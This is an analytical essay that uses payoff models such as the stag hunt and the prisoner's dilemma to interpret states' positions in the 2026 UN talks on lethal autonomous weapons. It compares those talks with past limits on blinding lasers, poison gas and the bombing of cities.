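A pact that raises the cost of war also takes away some of a state's threats. If those threats would win concessions from weaker states regardless of what the state's main rival does, the concessions count towards m in the payoff model. The next table starts from the stag hunt with an accident cost of 5.

| Value of concessions lost under a pact | m | T | R | P | S | Result |
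|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −5 | −6 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −4.5 | −6 | Stag hunt |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −6 | Deadlock |

The state fears accidents equally in every row. In the third row it would still sign an enforceable pact, but it would be tempted to cheat. In the last row it would refuse to sign, because it gains more from threatening weak states than it would from mutual restraint with its rival. Two great powers with little ability to coerce each other could therefore fail to agree because each hopes to gain from threatening weaker states.

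This calculation should include only concessions that depend on delegation. If a state could win most of its concessions with remotely operated drones, it might be in the second row, where a pact needs more trust than before but no penalty.

The concessions may also be smaller than a government expects. Cebul and colleagues, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, cite a study of 15 prominent American attempts at coercive diplomacy that found no complete successes, despite American power. They argue that a target must believe both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will prevent it. Greater power makes the threat of punishment more believable but the assurance less so, which gives powerful states a reason to build a reputation for restraint, here meaning holding back after a target complies. A state that cannot recall its weapons, like the United States in Leys's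 submarine scenario, would struggle to give that assurance, so keeping a human in control could make its threats more effective.

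## What do states' decisions reveal about their payoffs?

Governments do not publish how they rank the four outcomes, so observers have to infer the rankings from what governments do. A build-up of autonomous weapons is weak evidence of a government's ranking, because mutual delegation is an equilibrium of both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

The more two states distrust each other, the less an observer can learn about their payoffs from seeing both delegate. Suppose the observer at first thinks the states are equally likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, where both always delegate, or a stag hunt. If both would delegate half the time in a stag hunt, seeing them do so should raise the observer's estimate of the probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 50% to 67%. If mistrust would make both delegate 90% of the time in a stag hunt, the estimate should rise to only 53%.

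### Evidence that could separate the games

A choice is more informative if the observer knows what the state expected of its rival. Let q again be the probability, in the state's judgement, that its rival will restrain. If the state delegates, it must expect to do at least as well as by restraining, so

q(R − T) ≤ (1 − q)(P − S).

If the state restrains, the inequality is reversed. R − T is what a state loses by delegating against a restrained rival. It is positive in a stag hunt and negative in a prisoner's dilemma. In the next table, P − S is 1, as in the stag hunt with an accident cost of 5.

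| Confidence that the rival will restrain (q) | If the state delegates | If the state restrains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | R − T is at most 9 | R − T is at least 9 |
| 50% | R − T is at most 1 | R − T is at least 1 |
| 90% | R − T is at most 0.11 | R − T is at least 0.11 |
| 100% | R − T is at most 0 | R − T is at least 0 |

A state that fears its rival will delegate may delegate too, even if it strongly prefers mutual restraint. Delegation shows that T is at least as high as R only if the state was sure that its rival would not delegate. Restraint is most informative when a state keeps humans in control even though it expects its rival to delegate.

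The prospect of retaliation makes it harder to infer a state's payoffs from its restraint, because a state in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may hold back for fear of what its rival would do later. The clearest test is therefore how a state treats a rival that is holding back and could not retaliate in kind.

Conditional offers are less useful, because a state in a prisoner's dilemma would make them as readily as one in a stag hunt. A serious offer is evidence against deadlock, but it does not show whether the state would be tempted to cheat.

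The amount a state would give up for verification has the same limit. If inspections would make a pact hold, a state in the starting prisoner's dilemma should give up as much as 2 per round for them, and a state in the stag hunt with an accident cost of 5 should give up as much as 5. But a state in the prisoner's dilemma would also give up as much as 5 if the extra loss x rose from 1 to 4, which would lower P to −5. This amount measures how much worse mutual delegation is than mutual restraint. A state in deadlock would give up nothing, but a state that refuses inspectors may only be protecting military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman argue.

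### The treaty talks of 2026

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They hold a review conference every five years.

The December 2021 conference ended without an agreement to negotiate. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. It counted 40 countries in favour of new law, including China, which wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. An American proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct won little support.

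By September 2026 a group of government experts had drafted "elements for an instrument". On the last day of the group's talks, American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed from the text, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation. One would have required humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack, and others would have required the weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable". The revised text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for obeying international law.

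In October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to the role of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state backed Russia's demand. The United States proposed a five-year process to draw up optional guidelines. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New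 Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to limit or prevent killing by machines without human control. Three campaign groups, including Human Rights Watch (2026), had asked for a binding protocol within a year.

Member states reached the compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). They will "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", the conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference did not decide what legal form the instrument should take. Anews reports that the expert group will make a recommendation, including on whether it should become a binding protocol.

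The next table compares the October vote with the same committee's vote in 2023. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records the 2023 vote.

| State | Vote in 2023 | Vote in 2026 | Position at the review conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Against | Opposed binding rules and delayed the talks |
| United States | Neither against nor abstaining | Against | Opposed binding rules and proposed optional guidelines |
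| Israel | Abstained | Against | Opposed binding rules |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Ambiguous |

Ukraine, one of the heaviest users of drones, did not vote against either resolution. India opposed the first but not the second.

### What the votes and vetoes reveal

A state that wants mutual restraint could still vote against binding rules, so such a vote does not prove deadlock. Suppose a government would keep any treaty it signed but doubts that its rival would. In the stag hunt with an accident cost of 5 and a loss l of 10, both sides delegate without a treaty, and the government gets −5. With a treaty, it gets 0 if its rival complies and −10 if its rival cheats. It should refuse to sign if it thinks the chance of compliance is below 50%, even though mutual restraint is its favourite outcome. A deadlocked state would refuse even if it were certain that its rival would comply.

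Votes in favour are also hard to interpret, because a state with no prospect of building advanced autonomous weapons gives up little by supporting a ban. Most of the 163 votes therefore reveal almost nothing about the great powers' payoffs. The support of France, Germany and Italy is more informative, because all three have large arms industries. They are among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. But they also have a powerful ally that has not promised restraint, so they may lose less by restraining themselves.

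The wording of a resolution matters too. Support hardly changed between 2023, when 164 states voted in favour, and 2026. The full Assembly's vote on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) was similar, at 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. But the 2023 text asked mainly for governments' views and a report, and the 2026 text called for negotiations, so supporters were evidently willing to ask for more over time.

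The stronger wording might also explain why the United States joined the opponents in 2026, but an earlier vote makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In December 2025 the United States, Russia and Israel were among five states that opposed a resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. That resolution only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States therefore resists even mild measures, which suggests either that its present government dislikes such processes in general or that it values military AI highly.

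A state's vote on a resolution can differ from its policy. In the same session, the United States, Britain and France voted against a resolution demanding human control over the command of nuclear weapons. Yet Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that a year earlier, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The change of president may explain the American vote, or the United States may have objected to the resolution's reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons rather than to human control.

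Consensus rules make governments' preferences even harder to infer. Suppose three governments would each lose 3 from a binding treaty, and any of them would lose 1 in reputation by openly blocking it. One veto is enough to stop the treaty, so if one government blocks it, the other two do best to stay quiet. An anonymous diplomat said in Geneva that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. These remarks, from an AFP report in Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, could both be true.

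In 2023 Russia opposed the committee's resolution on the grounds that it undermined work under the Convention. In 2026 Russia obstructed that work too, so its objection cannot be only to the forum. Its conduct fits either deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma in which it expects its enemies to cheat. Campaigners suggested that Russia simply wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

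China's position fits several games. A ban on use alone would let it keep tested software in reserve. A state in a stag hunt would want that reserve in case its rival delegated, while a state in a prisoner's dilemma would want it to cheat. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, describes China's stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

### The promise made in Shenzhen

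Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen two days before the Geneva conference ended. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The two governments could keep this promise and still delegate. A general could satisfy the wording by ordering an attack, then send drones that choose every target themselves. The promise also covers only "major" operations, which might not include a clash between patrols at a disputed reef.

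It is also unclear whether both sides understood the agreement the same way. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi as saying the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". That is vaguer than Bessent's version and does not mention military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

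A promise this vague commits a state to so little that the state could make it in any of the games, including deadlock. It could still help in a stag hunt, where cheap talk sometimes does, if the two governments later define what they meant. If either government offered to let the other check disputed attacks, that would be much better evidence that the government making the offer wants the pact to work.

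Trump had seemed unwilling to offer that kind of access in September, when the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about AI in general, but if he thinks the same way about autonomous weapons, the remark could mean that he places a high value on being the only side to delegate, or that he fears inspectors would help China catch up. A state could have that fear even if it had no wish to delegate alone.

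### What armed forces are doing

American policy at home is stricter in some respects than the text American diplomats accepted abroad. The Pentagon's 2023 directive still requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, though Trump ordered a revision in June. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, another account of the Post's investigation, reports that several of the directive's provisions resemble those the diplomats helped remove in Geneva.

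This difference has two main explanations. The United States may be willing to follow such rules but not to let other states judge its compliance. Or it may have wanted the rules out of the international text because it intends to drop them at home. The revised directive should help decide between the two. If the United States keeps the safeguards while its rivals remain free to delegate, it probably does so in large part because it fears accidents.

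Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that on 30 September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' AI and drone capabilities. The plan shows that the Pentagon expects military benefits from these technologies, but not whether those benefits depend on letting machines select targets, since such a command could also operate drones under human control. Even if the command did let machines select targets, the reason might be fear of China rather than hope of an advantage over a restrained rival.

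The 2026 war with Iran comes closer to a useful test, because Iran was unlikely to be able to respond in kind. The Post reported that the American military used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, although many people could have reviewed targets at once. Humans were still supposed to approve the attacks.

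At face value, the United States left the decision to humans even though it had little to fear from retaliation with similar weapons, which is some evidence that T was not above R. But American forces were already so much stronger that full delegation may have added little to g, and the Pentagon may not yet have trusted the software. The same government could choose differently against China.

The facts from other battlefields are disputed. Experts cited by IBTimes UK say there is no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, says armed forces have already tested or deployed such weapons, including in Ukraine. Russia's V2U would be an example if Ukrainian intelligence is right about it.

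If the experts are right, even Russia and Ukraine are still mostly practising restraint, probably because full delegation does not yet bring enough extra benefit to make up for its mistakes, particularly when an operator can choose a target and let the drone fly the last part alone. Trust can hardly be the reason, and fear of future retaliation is a weak explanation because each side already attacks the other with almost everything it has. If the mistakes do explain the restraint, it may end when the software improves.

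If the campaigners are right about Russia, Ukraine's conduct is better evidence of its payoffs. Although it is short of soldiers, Ukraine largely keeps operators in charge of choosing targets. A state that shows restraint while certain that its rival delegates must rank restraining alone (S) at least as high as mutual delegation (P), as in chicken or when restraint is dominant. But Ukraine may keep operators in charge only because it lacks reliable software, and its ranking could change within months.

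### Blinding lasers

Past agreements offer evidence from weapons whose history is better known. Scharre and Lamberth compare attempts at arms control from ancient times to the present, and count one as successful if it restrained states' behaviour. They first ask how states weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness". They then ask whether a limit is feasible, which depends on how clear it is, whether armies can obey it in war, whether rivals can see violations and how many states must take part.

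In the payoff model, military value raises g, l and m, while stigma raises n or a. Visible violations make retaliation faster.

The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently is one of the clearest successes. It is a protocol to the same Convention that hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. Scharre and Lamberth attribute its success partly to the stigma attached to the injury, though they admit it isn't obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed. The ban is also narrow, so armies give up very little by accepting it. They may still use "dazzlers", which blind a person temporarily.

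In the payoff model, this means both g and l are small. If each is 0.5 and the other starting numbers stay the same, T is −0.5, P is −2 and S is −0.5, so restraint is dominant. The ban then succeeds without inspectors, trust or a threat of retaliation, so it is a poor test of whether a treaty could restrain states strongly tempted to cheat.

The ban on blinding lasers offers a lesson about drafting because it covers lasers intended to cause permanent blindness and does not depend on technical details that might change. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. States could still use other autonomous weapons against missiles or vehicles, with restrictions. But drones that attack people have been very useful in Ukraine, so states would probably give up more than they did with lasers.

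### Poison gas

Gas had more military value. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which restrict their vision and breathing and make their shooting less accurate. The first modern restriction on gas, in the Hague declarations of 1899, covered gas-filled projectiles but not gas in canisters, which Germany used early in the First World War.

Before the 1925 ban on using gas took effect, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. A state could make such a conditional offer in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. States' later conduct helps to distinguish the two. In the Second World War, Germany used gas extensively but never against powers that could retaliate in kind. The Syrian leader Bashar al-Assad used gas against his own people without fear of a similar response.

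These governments held back only where they faced retaliation, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma in which the threat of reprisal sustained restraint. The German evidence is imperfect because Germany used gas mainly to murder prisoners, which was not a decision about how to fight a battle.

Stigma mattered too. Most states have not used gas even against enemies that could not retaliate, and Scharre and Lamberth attribute restraint to both fear and "internal norms of appropriateness". Using gas may bring those states so much shame that they would rather both sides abstain than be the only side to use it. It is hard to separate the effect of shame from that of having explosives that work better.

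### The bombing of cities

Attempts to protect cities from air attack failed. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared Britain would respond in kind. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake at night, Britain retaliated, and restraint collapsed.

Britain could easily detect the bombing of its capital, but it could not tell whether the bombing was deliberate. The pattern resembles the model in which one misread incident ends restraint for good. The rules also allowed bombing only in some circumstances, and states extended it to forbidden targets. Because bombers had great military value, both sides had strong reasons to continue once restraint had broken down.

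Gas and city bombing make an unusually good comparison because Britain and Germany could use both against each other in the Second World War, so their mutual trust and the likely length of the war were the same in each case. They abandoned restraint in bombing but did not use gas against each other, so the reason must lie in the weapons or the rules. Bombers were more valuable than gas, and "no gas" was a simpler rule than one that allowed some air raids. This comparison alone cannot show which difference mattered more.

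| Case | Military value | Could rivals see a violation? | Stigma | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low, because substitutes remain legal | No formal inspections, but little reason to cheat | Strong | Restraint has held |
| Poison gas | Moderate | Yes, when used in battle | Strong | Mostly held where retaliation was possible |
| Bombing of cities | High | Yes, but not whether it was deliberate | Too weak to stop it | Restraint collapsed |

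Scharre and Lamberth also mention that Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War without a treaty, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with it. The bayonet put its own users in serious danger and had little military value, so Germany was better off giving it up whatever the enemy did.

### Where autonomous weapons fit

Autonomous weapons could prove as valuable as bombers, at least where jamming is heavy or targets move quickly. Violations are harder to detect than in any of the three cases. Autonomous weapons do carry a stigma, but it is uneven. The United Nations secretary-general, the Pope and the Red Cross have called for binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

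The technology is also spreading, so a successful limit would need more participants than the Cold War treaties between two superpowers. Scharre and Lamberth add that a ban is hard to call successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. Campaigners have proposed negotiating a treaty outside the Convention, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties did. That would avoid the veto, but it would restrain the main military powers only if the resulting stigma changed their payoffs.

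The debate in Geneva over whether rules on autonomous weapons should be legally binding may matter less than it seems. Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has had little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, while informal export controls on chemical and biological weapons have worked. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any agreement. A binding treaty might still strengthen the stigma against autonomous weapons, but a clear voluntary rule that the major powers followed would do more than a binding one that let each of them decide what counts as human control.

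The historical record cannot show how likely such a rule is to succeed, because many of the successful limits covered weapons of little military value. The number of successes therefore makes restraint look easier than it would be for a weapon that armies badly want.
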